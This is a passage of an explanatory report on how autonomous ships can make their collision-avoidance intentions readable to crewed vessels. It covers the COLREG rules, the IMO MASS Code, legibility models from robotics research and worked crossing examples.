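# How autonomous ships can make their intentions clear to human-crewed ships

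## How ships avoid each other and what changes without a crew

Autonomous ships are ships on which software can make the navigation decisions for at least part of a voyage. Official texts call them maritime autonomous surface ships (MASS). A small number now carry passengers, containers and survey equipment, and they share the water with crewed ships, which here means all vessels steered by people on board, from tankers to leisure craft. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972 (COLREG) apply to all of these vessels on the high seas and connected waters. The people who drafted COLREG assumed that each ship would have an officer on the bridge. To apply the rules, that officer has to judge what another ship is doing and what it will probably do next. The second judgement is harder when the officer doesn't know whether a person or software is steering the other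 ship.

### An ordinary crossing

Two crewed cargo ships are in open water on a clear night, each moving at 12 knots. One is heading north. The other is heading west and is about eight nautical miles away, ahead and to the right of the first. The officer on the northbound ship sees two white masthead lights, the lower one to the left of the higher, and a red light beneath them. Ships show red on the port (left) side and green on the starboard (right) side, and the lower masthead light is nearer the bow, so the officer is seeing the port side of a ship moving from right to left. The officer takes a compass bearing of the lights and repeats it some minutes later. The bearing has hardly changed and the ship is closer, which under Rule 7 of COLREG means there is a risk of collision.

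The officer on the westbound ship sees a green light on the port bow, also on a steady bearing, and reaches the same conclusion. Under Rule 15, the northbound ship is the give-way ship and must keep out of the way, because it has the other ship on its starboard side. The westbound ship is the stand-on ship and must at first hold its course and speed.

Each officer now relies on a guess about what the other will do. The northbound officer plans to turn right and pass behind the westbound ship, which works only if the westbound ship keeps its course and speed. The westbound officer does so and watches for the northbound ship's two masthead lights to draw together, which will show that it is turning. If the lights stay apart, the westbound officer starts to wonder whether the northbound officer has not noticed the westbound ship, is busy with a third ship, or plans to turn later. Rule 17 also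 governs how long the westbound officer may wait.

The two officers can keep their ships apart without telling each other anything because both learned the same rules, and each can assume that a trained person on the other bridge has much the same view and concerns.

COLREG divides the meetings of two power-driven ships in sight of one another into three types:

- **Overtaking (Rule 13).** One ship comes up on another from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam, the sector from which only the stern light is visible at night. The overtaking ship gives way until it is past and clear.
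- **Head-on (Rule 14).** The ships meet on opposite or nearly opposite courses. Both turn to starboard, and there is no stand-on ship.
- **Crossing (Rule 15).** The ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if it can, avoids crossing ahead of the other.

The difficult cases are near the boundaries between types of encounter. Suppose a faster ship approaches another from behind and to the right, very close to the 22.5-degree line between crossing and overtaking. The faster ship must give way if it is overtaking, and the slower ship must give way if they are crossing. If the faster ship's officer thinks they are crossing and the slower ship's officer thinks it is being overtaken, both will hold their course and speed, each expecting the other to move. COLREG tells an officer in doubt to assume that they are overtaking, but this doesn't help if the faster ship's officer is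 sure that the ships are crossing.

The roles also depend on the type of vessel and the visibility. Under Rule 18, a power-driven ship generally keeps clear of sailing vessels and boats engaged in fishing. When ships cannot see one another in fog, Rule 19 applies and neither is the stand-on ship.

### What the officer can measure

Rule 5 requires a proper lookout by sight and hearing and by every other available means. On a merchant ship, those means include radar, which measures the range and bearing of anything that returns an echo and, after tracking it for a while, calculates its course and speed. Radar needs no cooperation from the other vessel, although a small wooden or fibreglass boat may give a weak echo that is lost among the waves. Ships equipped with the automatic identification system (AIS) broadcast their identity, position, course and speed by radio, and other ships receive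 this data along with any errors in it. A successor to AIS, called VDES, enters the international rules in 2028. Officers on different ships can also talk by VHF radio. An electronic chart shows depths, channels and the ship's own planned route, and it helps officers guess what another ship will do, since a ship nearing a bend in a channel is probably about to turn.

Many of the people an autonomous ship will meet have little electronic equipment. SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, requires AIS on passenger ships, on cargo ships of 300 gross tonnage and above on international voyages, and on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on domestic voyages. Most leisure boats and many small fishing boats fall outside those requirements. Someone in a small sailing boat may have only a compass and perhaps a handheld radio, and must judge the other ship almost entirely by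 its lights, shape and movement.

Where the instruments exist, they boil an encounter down to two numbers. The closest point of approach (CPA) is the smallest distance the two ships will reach if both hold course and speed, and TCPA is the time until then. Let **r** be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. After a time *t* the relative position is **r** + **v***t*. The square of its length is a quadratic in *t*, which is smallest at

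TCPA = −**r**·**v** / |**v**|²

and the distance at that moment is

CPA = |**r** + **v**·TCPA|.

A negative TCPA means the ships have already passed their closest point. If both ships have the same velocity, **v** is zero, so the distance between them never changes and the formula is undefined.

In the crossing above, suppose the westbound ship is 6 miles east and 5.5 miles north of the northbound ship. Its relative velocity is 12 knots west and 12 knots south. Then **r**·**v** = −138 and |**v**|² = 288, so TCPA is 0.48 hours, or 29 minutes, and CPA is about 0.35 miles, or 650 metres. That is uncomfortably close for two large ships in open water, and the northbound ship would cross ahead. If the northbound ship turns 30 degrees to starboard at once, CPA rises to about 1.8 miles and it passes behind the westbound ship.

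The same figures show why officers watch the bearing. Over the first ten minutes without a turn, the distance shrinks from 8.1 to 5.3 miles, while the bearing changes by little more than one degree.

Both numbers assume that the two ships will hold course and speed. The westbound officer reads 0.35 miles and 29 minutes whether the northbound officer will turn in the next minute or has fallen asleep. CPA measures the danger in the ships' present motion, but the westbound officer still has to guess what the northbound officer intends.

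### What "autonomous" covers

If the northbound ship is autonomous, software could decide on the turn, or the decision could fall to an officer on board who supervises the software or to an operator in a remote operations centre (a place ashore or on another vessel from which people supervise or control the ship). A person could also take over from the software ten minutes later.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, once sorted autonomous ships into four degrees: crewed with automated support, remotely controlled with a crew on board, remotely controlled without a crew on board, and fully autonomous. Each degree describes a whole ship, which is too coarse for a ship whose arrangements change during a voyage. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, the MASS Code, does not use these degrees. It defines a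 MASS as a ship that "to a varying degree, can operate independently of human interaction", and treats each function separately. A function is autonomous if equipment can determine the control action without human intervention under specified conditions, and remotely operated if it is operated from outside the ship. Navigation has four parts (voyage planning, situational awareness, avoiding collisions and groundings, and following the route), any of which may be autonomous or remotely operated. Adding automation to a conventional ship does not by itself make it a MASS.

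The mode may also change between phases of one voyage. For example, in June 2026 the shipowner Polaris Shipping, the technology firm Avikus, its parent HD Hyundai Heavy Industries and the classification society ABS began a study to design a bridge that can be left empty on a 325,000-tonne ore carrier. The bridge would be empty only in specific low-risk conditions such as open-ocean passage, according to MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026). Polaris will use the ship's own operating data, including crew response times, to decide when the bridge can be left empty, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*.

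Traffic can be part of that boundary. The MASS Code's template for describing a ship's limits includes, as an example, a maximum number of ships within six nautical miles. Similarly, Satoru Kuwahara, project director of Japan's programme, says in NYK's *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026) that the design allows for human intervention when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is significantly elevated, or when the system becomes less stable. Approaching ships can therefore cause control to pass from software to a person, so a crew may be dealing with software at eight miles and a person at three.

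Autonomy can also mean a smaller crew rather than no crew. Kuwahara gives the example of a coastal cargo ship of about 749 gross tons, which normally has six people for navigation watches, working two at a time in three shifts. If the system replaces one person in each pair, three are enough, but the ship looks the same from another ship's bridge.

### Which ships sail in late 2026

There are still few ships with nobody on board, as IMO (2026) acknowledged when it adopted the Code. Most of the larger autonomous ships in service carry people. Japan has four autonomous ships in commercial operation under MEGURI2040, a programme funded by the Nippon Foundation, a grant-making body. The Nippon Foundation (2026) lists their sizes and routes. Norway has the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and two vessels owned by the grocery group ASKO, *Marit* and *Therese*.

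| Ship | Type and length | Waters | People and supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto* | Passenger ferry, 66 m | Seto Inland Sea | Crew aboard with manual override |
| *Genbu* | Container ship, 135 m | Kobe to Tokyo, with calls between | Crew aboard, support from shore |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2* | Ro-ro cargo ship, 174 m | Hitachi to Kushiro | Crew aboard, support from shore |
| *Mikage* | Container ship, 65 m | Kobe to Nagoya | Crew aboard, support from shore |
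| *Yara Birkeland* | Container ship | Norway | Bridge team aboard during a shore-supervision trial, February 2026 |
| *Marit* | Electric cargo vessel | Oslofjord | Two people aboard in July 2026, awaiting final approval |
| *Reach Remote 1* | Survey and inspection vessel, 24 m | Offshore | Nobody aboard, operators ashore |

Ships publicised as autonomous can still have crew aboard. The Nippon Foundation writes of "fully autonomous" and even "crewless" operation, and of autonomy "equivalent to Level 4", a label from self-driving cars for operation without human intervention in designated areas. NYK notes that the label is provisional because IMO and others are still discussing definitions for ships. Kuwahara describes an unmanned bridge with personnel still on the vessel, but a photograph in The Nippon Foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member watching the screens on *Genbu*'s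 bridge at night. On the ferry, experienced crew stay aboard and can take over by hand, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*.

Japanese inspectors certify autonomous ships in two stages. After the first inspection, a ship counts as an "initial-stage autonomous ship", and people must take part in every task the navigation system performs. After the second, it may sail with its ordinary crew and without the system's developers on board. *Olympia Dream Seto* passed the first inspection in July 2025 and the second in December 2025.

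Norway's operators have moved people ashore in stages. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for shore-based operation of one vessel in July 2025 and of two vessels per operator in October. A trial with three vessels began in February 2026, with one operator ashore coordinating with bridge teams on *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*.

Small working vessels have gone further. Fenstad (2026) reports in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* that Reach Subsea's first two uncrewed vessels now sail in the North Sea and in Australian waters. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, runs several uncrewed surveillance vessels at once in the Middle East from one control centre. Its executive Haagensen (2026) writes in *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People* that "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended".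 For now, the market is in small vessels like these. Reiner (2026) judges in *Autonomy Offshore* that sending a large cargo ship across an ocean without a crew remains a longer-term challenge.

A shore crew may not be watching each of its ships closely. Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, describes a system from the SEAMLESS research project in which the shore crew normally sees only the most critical information about each of several ships. If a ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts the crew and switches the screens to a full view of that ship. If several run into difficulty at once, another shore crew takes over some of them. An officer on another ship who calls by radio may therefore reach a competent navigator who began looking at the situation only a minute ago, and the officer cannot see this from outside.

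### The MASS Code

IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the voluntary MASS Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and the Code took effect on 1 July. IMO plans to gather experience with the Code, expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, and intends it to enter into force on 1 January 2032.

The Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which mainly means ships of 500 gross tonnage and above on international voyages. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. As worded, it covers hardly any of the ships in the table. *Olympia Dream Seto* carries passengers, the Japanese and Norwegian cargo ships work domestic routes, and *Reach Remote 1* is too small, though IMO invites governments to apply the Code to smaller vessels as far as practicable. The Polaris ore carrier is the kind of ship the Code covers.

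Approval has five steps, which may overlap: preliminary design development, preliminary design approval, testing and simulation, final approval, and operation. Throughout, the owner or builder works from a concept of operations, a document that sets out what the ship will do, in which modes and within which limits. Simulation may support full-scale tests but should not replace them. Remote operators should take part in validating the systems in real scenarios, but the Code has no matching provision for navigators on other ships.

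The text is conservative about collisions. Under paragraph 16.2, a MASS should comply with COLREG, and under paragraph 16.4.3, its navigation system should have a means of acting in accordance with COLREG, in good time and without creating an intolerable risk to other ships. A MASS has no privilege over conventional ships under paragraph 8.1.1, so a ship that would be the give-way ship with a crew is still the give-way ship without one. A human master remains responsible in every mode, and may work from a remote operations centre but should be on board if anyone else is.

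The Code also sets out duties of transparency towards the people who build, inspect and operate the ship. Paragraph 9.13 calls for transparency "in the system design for systems operations and decision-making processes". Under paragraph 10.4, software should be transparent and explainable so that "relevant personnel" understand the technology and how it works. Nothing in the Code's 24 chapters or its annexes calls for a ship to display its mode or intention to other ships, beyond the lights and signals that COLREG already requires of all ships.

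A few of the Code's provisions come close to addressing this. Remote operators should be able to communicate through the ship and exchange timely information with "third parties", for which the Code gives port authorities, pilots and traffic services as examples. After a security incident, the ship's systems should provide enough information to keep other ships safe. When control moves from one place to another, the current control location should be clearly indicated, but only in the remote operations centre and on board.

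The omission matters most when something goes wrong. A MASS that can no longer stay within its approved limits should enter a fallback state, a predefined condition such as stopping. The response should avoid harm to other ships, and under paragraph 8.4.5 the ship should be able to notify its onboard crew and remote operators. Suppose the westbound ship in the crossing example, the stand-on ship, is autonomous, loses its link to shore and slows to a stop. The northbound officer has already turned to pass behind it, expecting it to keep moving, and it is now much closer to the new course than planned. The operators ashore see an alarm on their screens, but the northbound officer has to work out why the radar plot no longer makes sense.

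## What it means for a ship's intentions to be legible

An officer who sees another ship slow down for no visible reason has to work backwards from its movement to its intention. When a person is steering, "intention" has its ordinary meaning. When software is steering, the word is shorthand for the manoeuvre that the planning software has selected and will carry out unless something changes. Ships at risk of collision communicate indirectly, so an autonomous controller should behave in a way that crewed ships can interpret, according to *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021). Researchers have several words for such behaviour and don't always mean the same thing by them. Four properties need separating:

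- **Legibility** is how early and surely an observer can infer a ship's intention from what it does.
- **Predictability** is how closely a ship's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its intention would expect.
- **Rule compliance** is agreement of the ship's conduct with COLREG, whether or not others can read it.
- **Transparency** is making the ship's mode, perception or plans available to people, by any channel.

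An investigator could judge most of a ship's compliance with the rules from its recorded tracks. Legibility and predictability depend on who is watching and what that person already knows. Transparency depends on what information designers and operators make available, and people may still misunderstand that information.

The literature often treats legibility and transparency as the same thing. Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues (2018) do so in *Explicability?*, a taxonomy of the field. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) calls a ship's intentions "transparent" when its avoiding action is substantial and visible. A clear turn does let others see what the ship plans to do. But it can't show whether software is in charge, and it is weak evidence that the ship has detected a particular small boat.

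### From a partial path to a goal

The distinction between legibility and predictability comes from research on robot arms. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, argued that the two can conflict. When a robot hand reaches for the right-hand one of two bottles that stand close together, someone who knows the goal expects it to go straight there, so the straight path is predictable. Someone who doesn't know the goal learns little from the first half of that path, because the hand could be going to either bottle. A path that swings wide to the right is more legible, because this person can tell the goal almost at once, but it slightly surprises the person who already knew the goal.

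Predictability therefore runs from a known goal to an expected path, and legibility runs from a partial path to a goal. Dragan and colleagues model the second inference with Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) · P(goal)

The last term is how likely the observer thought the goal was before anything moved. The middle term is how likely this movement would be if that were the goal. The sign ∝ means the results are scaled so that the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1.

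To fill in the middle term, the model assumes that people expect efficient movement. Each path has a cost *C*, such as the sum of its squared speeds, and a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. The predictability score of a complete path is simply exp(−*C*). For legibility, let *V*(*x*) be the lowest cost of reaching a given goal from point *x*. With an approximation that Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, set out in full, the rule becomes

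P(goal | path so far) ∝ exp(*V*(start) − *V*(now)) · P(goal)

The effort already spent is the same for every goal, so it doesn't help an observer tell them apart. The difference lies in how much the ship's movement has reduced the effort needed to reach each goal. A path is therefore legible if it brings the ship closer to its true goal faster than to the others.

An observer who works out the goal only at the last moment has gained nothing, so the legibility score gives more weight to early belief. For a movement that lasts from 0 to *T*,

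legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to *t*) · *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *f*(*t*) can be *T* − *t*, which starts high and falls to zero at the end.

Dragan and colleagues tested the theory on 432 people recruited online, using videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB and a human arm. Some participants drew the path they expected, watched a video and rated the match from 1 to 7. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. Their scores, which combined speed and correctness, averaged 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable paths, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. The predictable paths matched expectations better, with ratings 0.8 points higher on average. Both effects were real but small, and the choice of path accounted for about 2% of the variation in each.

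HERB was the exception, because participants found its "legible" path at least as expected as its "predictable" one. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object and got five different answers. One person thought the hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected the robot to move one joint at a time. The planner's observer model (its assumption about what a person sees and infers) was wrong for this robot, and no single model would have suited all five people.

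Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish "explicability", a match with the observer's expectations, from "predictability", which is higher when the observer sees fewer ways the plan could continue. For example, an officer who knew that a give-way ship meant to give way would not be surprised if it turned to starboard or slowed down, but would not know which to plan for.

### A worked example at sea

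In the crossing described earlier, the autonomous northbound ship has to give way, and an officer on the westbound ship watches for the turn. The figures here are invented. The officer considers two possibilities, "holding course" and "giving way", and starts by treating them as equally likely. A ship holding course should show an apparent heading change of 0° on average, with a standard deviation of 3° because of waves, steering and measurement error. A ship giving way should show a change of 30° on average, with a standard deviation of 10° because ships turn by different amounts. Both distributions are normal.

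If the officer sees a change of 4°, it is 1.3 standard deviations from what holding course would produce and 2.6 from what giving way would produce. Given the different widths of the two curves, this change is about 40 times as likely if the ship is holding course, so the officer's belief that it is giving way is about 2%. A change of 12° is four standard deviations from holding course and only 1.8 from giving way. The odds are then about 177 to 1 in favor of giving way, and the belief rises to about 99%.

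| Apparent change | Belief in giving way, from equal odds | The same, if the officer began 90% sure of it | From equal odds, with a 6° spread for holding course |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4° | 2% | 18% | 2% |
| 8° | 48% | 89% | 11% |
| 12° | 99% | over 99% | 47% |

A legibility figure means little without a description of the observer. The ship makes the same turn in every column, but an officer who trusts it to follow COLREG needs a smaller turn to be convinced, and an officer with a poor view needs a larger one. An officer who distrusts autonomous ships and starts at 10% is still at only 9% after a change of 8°.

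Some marine planning software uses the same two categories, giving way and standing on, to classify other ships. *Active Learning-augmented Intention-aware Obstacle Avoidance of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in High-traffic Waters* (2024) describes earlier methods that do this for one pair of ships at a time, and lists the ambiguity of the rules as one of their difficulties.

### Hard cases

Suppose the northbound ship turns in small steps, so that it has turned another 4° each time the officer looks at it. The officer looks four times at equal intervals, and their belief that the ship is giving way is 2% at the first look, then 48%, 99% and 100%. If the looks have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the legibility score is 0.45. A ship that turned 30° before the first look would score almost exactly 1. Both ships may pass safely astern, as Rule 15 prefers. A real officer may also do worse than the formula,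 because someone who compares each view only with the previous one sees a change of 4° every time and may attribute it to the waves.

The ship that manoeuvres in small steps isn't fully compliant either, since Rule 8 calls for changes large enough to be readily apparent. COLREG thus requires legibility but doesn't guarantee it. A stand-on ship that holds its course is doing what Rule 17 requires and what everyone expects, but a ship with nobody keeping watch would hold its course too. The officer on the give-way ship can be certain that the other ship is holding course and still not know whether it would act if the give-way ship failed to.

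Two ships meet head-on and one of them turns 20° to port. Rule 14 requires a turn to starboard, so this turn breaks the rule and defeats the other officer's expectation, though the officer can clearly see which way the ship is turning. Yet the two-candidate model above, in which "giving way" means a turn of about 30° to starboard, absurdly puts the probability that the ship is giving way above 99.9%, because a ship holding its course would almost never appear to swing by 20°.

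The model fails because it doesn't allow for explanations outside its list of candidates. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) adds a candidate that stands for an unknown purpose or a malfunction and gives every possible behaviour the same small probability. If the officer initially gives this candidate a probability of 2% and treats all heading changes as equally likely under it, the turn to port raises its probability to more than 99%. After a turn of 12° to starboard, the probability that the ship is giving way is still about 98%.

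People do seem to reason like this. Sreedharan and colleagues showed participants a drawing of an office robot that might be fetching coffee or mail, and told them it might have other tasks. The robot took a roundabout path from which it could no longer reach the mail. Under the older formula, that would be strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that it was fetching neither. When the robot took a more ordinary path, 28 of 31 correctly answered coffee.

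Dragan and Srinivasa found a milder version of the problem. They exaggerated a dot's path by different amounts and found that legibility rose at first and then levelled off. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path. Those who saw the most exaggerated path were less confident than those who saw a moderately exaggerated one, and believed more strongly that the dot was heading for neither goal. Their remedy is a "trust region", a cap on how far a planner may depart from the expected path to make its goal clearer. A very large turn by a ship might suggest a steering failure or a new destination.

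A ship can be easy to anticipate and still be dangerous. For example, a ferry might always cross close ahead of other traffic, whatever the rules require. To local pilots who know this habit, the ferry is legible because they can tell from its first movement what it will do, and predictable because they can sketch its track in advance. But it is also breaking the rules and leaving very little room for error, and a visiting officer who expects it to give way will misread it until late in the encounter. Regular users of a waterway can overlook this danger because they are used to the ferry.

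A manoeuvre can be clear to one ship and misleading to another. When a northbound autonomous ship turns 30° to starboard to give way to a westbound ship, the westbound ship's officer understands at once. But the officer of a tanker heading north on a parallel course two miles to the east sees the ship turn towards the tanker, and can't tell whether this is a brief detour or a new course that will cut across. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) points out that COLREG assigns duties in pairs and doesn't explicitly address encounters among more than two ships. Dragan and Srinivasa's geometry has a similar limit. When a robot is heading for the middle one of three goals, swinging to either side suggests it is heading for one of the others, so the most legible path is straight. A ship in traffic has a separate legibility score for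 each observer, and its planner has to weigh whose misreading would do the most harm.

### Transparent to whom?

Most maritime research on transparency concerns the people who supervise the autonomous ship. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) distinguishes two meanings of the word in human factors research. "Seeing-through" automation is so unobtrusive that its user hardly notices it, as with a remote-controlled arm that responds instantly. "Seeing-into" automation lets its user see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. The paper reviews 17 experiments on the second kind and finds a general trend towards better awareness and performance, although results varied with the task. About half the experiments were military and none was maritime. In all of them, participants responded to the automation's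 proposals, supervised it or monitored it.

The same group, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues, then designed a display for ships. Their 2023 paper, *Operationalising Automation Transparency for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, proposes adding information to a radar screen in layers. The basic layer shows the system's decision as a planned track for the next three six-minute steps, with the letters "GW" if the ship intends to give way. The next layer adds the reasoning, such as which ships the system has classed as a risk and where its own ship has room to manoeuvre. The fullest layer adds everything the system has detected and the state of its sensors. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* summarises a later experiment with 34 navigators, in which transparency affected their awareness of the situation and their task performance, but not their mental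 workload.

One of the 2023 illustrations shows a system about to turn 12° to starboard. The supervisor reads this on the screen before the turn begins. An officer on another ship can only observe the turn itself, and in the worked example that officer is still undecided when the turn is two-thirds complete.

Even a planned route on a chart can mislead. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, put seven deck-officer students in a bridge simulator and told them they were supervising eight ships from ashore. When the system requested help, a student saw a suggested route on the electronic chart and had at least a minute before the ship had to manoeuvre. On average, the students rated their understanding of how the system reached its suggestions at 59 out of 100, and of how it built its picture of the traffic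 at 40. Five found the suggestions much harder to follow when the system was dealing with more than one ship. In one scenario, with two ships approaching from starboard, the route appeared to turn to port ahead of both, but it actually passed behind the nearer ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the other.

An experienced navigator, not an AI, had chosen every suggested route, and half were deliberately less than ideal. The students were misreading a human plan drawn on a chart. The scores are rough because there were only seven participants, but the misreading suggests that people may not understand a route just from seeing it displayed.

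Research on autonomous ships focuses more on their operators than on the crews of other ships. In *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) reviewed 100 studies of autonomous ships. Their search terms included "remote operator" but no term for the crews of other ships. They note that nearby seafarers find opaque software hard to predict, and they favour standard ways of communicating routes and intentions. But the framework they propose adjusts its explanations to the operator's mental state, and is meant to reduce the operator's workload and speed up takeovers. The more recent *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance* (2025) also offers the operator labels, diagrams and simulations, and *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) deals with explaining to human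 supervisors why the system chose one manoeuvre over another.

A smaller body of work considers observers outside the ship. In a discussion paper for the first international conference on autonomous ships, Porathe argues for methods that let other seafarers "look into the mind" of the ship, to see whether it has detected them and what it intends. The design study *Automation transparency* treats nearby ships and bystanders, as well as the operator, as audiences for information from a self-driving passenger ferry.

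Results from operators can't be assumed to hold for officers on passing ships. An operator can train on one system for months, call up more information and take control. An officer on a passing ship may meet the autonomous ship once, without any of its screens, while steering another ship. For that officer, knowing whether the autonomous ship will turn is much more useful than knowing the state of its sensors. A ship could fully meet the MASS Code's provision that software be explainable to "relevant personnel" while its intentions remain unclear to the crews of nearby ships.

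### From robot arms to ships

Some of the robot research should transfer well to ships. Dragan and colleagues had to guess what people thought an efficient reach looked like, and guessed wrong for HERB. Trained officers have all learned COLREG, so their expectations of a ship in a simple crossing probably differ less than those five people's expectations of HERB. Officers also have more time, because the two ships in the crossing have 29 minutes before their closest point, while the videos in the exaggeration experiment lasted 28 seconds.

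Much of that time may bring little information. A large ship responds slowly to its rudder, and a radar calculates course from past positions, so the displayed course lags behind the turn. As a rough indication of the effect, the last column of the table shows that doubling the spread for a ship that is holding course cuts the belief after a 12° change from 99% to 47%. The participants in the robot experiments had a clear view of a single moving object and a short list of places it might be going. But an officer may have a dozen echoes on the screen, and the possible intentions include waiting, slowing down and giving way to another ship.

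The participants also only watched, so a wrong guess about a bottle didn't change where the hand went. At sea, an officer who wrongly decides that the northbound ship isn't giving way may turn. The northbound ship's software must then choose a new manoeuvre, and the intention the officer was trying to infer no longer exists. Dragan and colleagues' formula has a fixed goal and an observer who only watches, so it can describe an encounter before the stand-on ship acts, but not two ships that keep adjusting to each other.

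Exaggerating a movement also has more serious drawbacks for a ship than for a robot arm. An arm that swings wide travels a little further, but a ship that turns 60° where 30° would do lengthens its voyage and may head towards a tanker that was previously in no danger. In open water, a planner can probably use a larger turn to make the ship's intentions clear, but in a crowded strait the ship could run out of room well before the other officers are sure what it is doing.

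## Manoeuvres that another bridge can read

Under Rule 8 of COLREG, any action to avoid a collision must be early and large enough for the other ship to notice, but the rule doesn't specify how early or how large in miles, minutes or degrees. Trained officers judge this from experience. Developers have to put numbers in their software, and they have chosen quite different ones.

### What Rule 8 requires

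Rule 8(a) of the COLREGs calls for action to avoid collision to be positive, "made in ample time" and in keeping with good seamanship. Rule 16 likewise requires the give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Early action gives the other ship's officer time to notice the turn, and gives both ships time to do more if the turn isn't enough.

A manoeuvre can also come too early. Porathe, in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, points out that software tracking ships at very long range might predict a close encounter hours before a human navigator would, and then turn the ship when the turn makes no sense to anyone nearby. An officer who doesn't yet see a risk of collision has no reason to read the turn as giving way.

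Under paragraph (b), a change of course or speed must, if circumstances allow, be "readily apparent to another vessel observing visually or by radar". *COLREG 2* (Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom, 2023), a Swedish simulation study, quotes the usual advice from Cockcroft and Lameijer's guide to the rules. A ship giving way in a crossing should preferably turn until the other ship is on its opposite bow, so that at night the other officer sees a different sidelight. It should then turn back gradually as the other ship passes.

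The same paragraph warns against a succession of small changes. Porathe describes a collision in the English Channel in which such changes played a part. The ferry *St. Germain*, from Dunkirk, was turning slowly to port to run down the outside of the traffic lanes and find a clearer place to cross. The pilot of a bulk carrier coming up the lane assumed that the ferry would cross ahead towards Dover, and gave way with a series of small turns to starboard. The ferry kept turning to port, the ships collided, and the ferry sank with loss of life. The pilot had also misjudged where the ferry was going, but one large turn would probably have given the ferry's captain a better chance of noticing that the bulk carrier was manoeuvring.

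Under paragraph (c), a change of course alone may be the most effective action if there is enough sea room and the change is timely, substantial and doesn't lead to another close encounter. Paragraph (d) requires the ships to pass at a safe distance, and the officer must keep checking that the action is working until the other ship is finally past and clear. Paragraph (e) requires a ship to slow down or stop if necessary to avoid a collision or to gain time to assess the situation.

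### Early, late and small turns in one crossing

Ship A is steering north at 12 knots. Ship B is 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of A, steering west at 12 knots. If neither ship changes course or speed, they will collide in 20 minutes. A has B on its starboard side, so A must give way.

Before A acts, B's motion relative to A points straight at A. Because the two speeds are equal, a turn of θ by A swings that relative motion by half of θ, so

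CPA = *d* · sin(θ/2)

where *d* is the distance between the ships when A turns. It is 5.7 miles at the start and 2.8 miles ten minutes later. The table treats every change of course or speed as instantaneous, so a real ship would do somewhat worse.

| What A does | CPA | How much closer together A's masthead lights look to B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns 30° to starboard at once | 1.5 miles | 63% |
| Turns 30° to starboard after ten minutes | 0.7 miles | 63% |
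| Turns 5° to starboard at once | 0.25 miles | 9% |
| Turns 5° every two minutes, six times | 1.1 miles | 9% at the first turn |
| Slows to 6 knots at once | 1.8 miles | No change |

Waiting ten minutes halves the distance and therefore the CPA. After that delay, A would have to turn more than 60° to pass at 1.5 miles.

The 5° turn is too small for A to pass safely or for B's officer to see. A's two masthead lights are at different points along the ship, so the gap between them depends on the angle from which B sees A, and a 9% change in that gap is easy to miss. Radar may not help either. According to Weber and colleagues, the international performance standard requires radar tracking to calculate CPA to within 0.3 miles, with 95% probability, and accuracy may be much worse while the other ship is manoeuvring. B's officer therefore can't reliably distinguish a CPA of 0.25 miles from a collision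 course.

Even the 30° turn falls short of Cockcroft and Lameijer's advice. It leaves B slightly on A's starboard bow, so B's officer keeps seeing A's green sidelight for another eight and a half minutes. A would have to turn more than 45° to show its red light immediately.

Slowing to 6 knots gives the largest CPA in the table but is the hardest action to see. B's officer still sees the same side of A, with the same lights the same distance apart. The compass bearing is little help early on, because after three minutes it has shifted by about 2° if A slowed and 3° if A turned 30°. A real ship also loses speed gradually because of its inertia, which delays the signal further. A turn changes the ship's appearance as soon as the bow swings, so a change of course is usually visible sooner than a change of speed.

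An officer with a clear view can often see another ship turn before the turn shows on a screen. Radar calculates the new course from past positions, which takes time. AIS reports the ship's heading directly, but its messages can arrive late. Weber and colleagues note that both kinds of data typically lag, and that a small change of course may not show up at all at some distances and angles. In poor visibility, the manoeuvring ship therefore has to turn further and hold its new course for longer to make the turn as clear as it would be in good visibility.

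### Readability as a term in the planner

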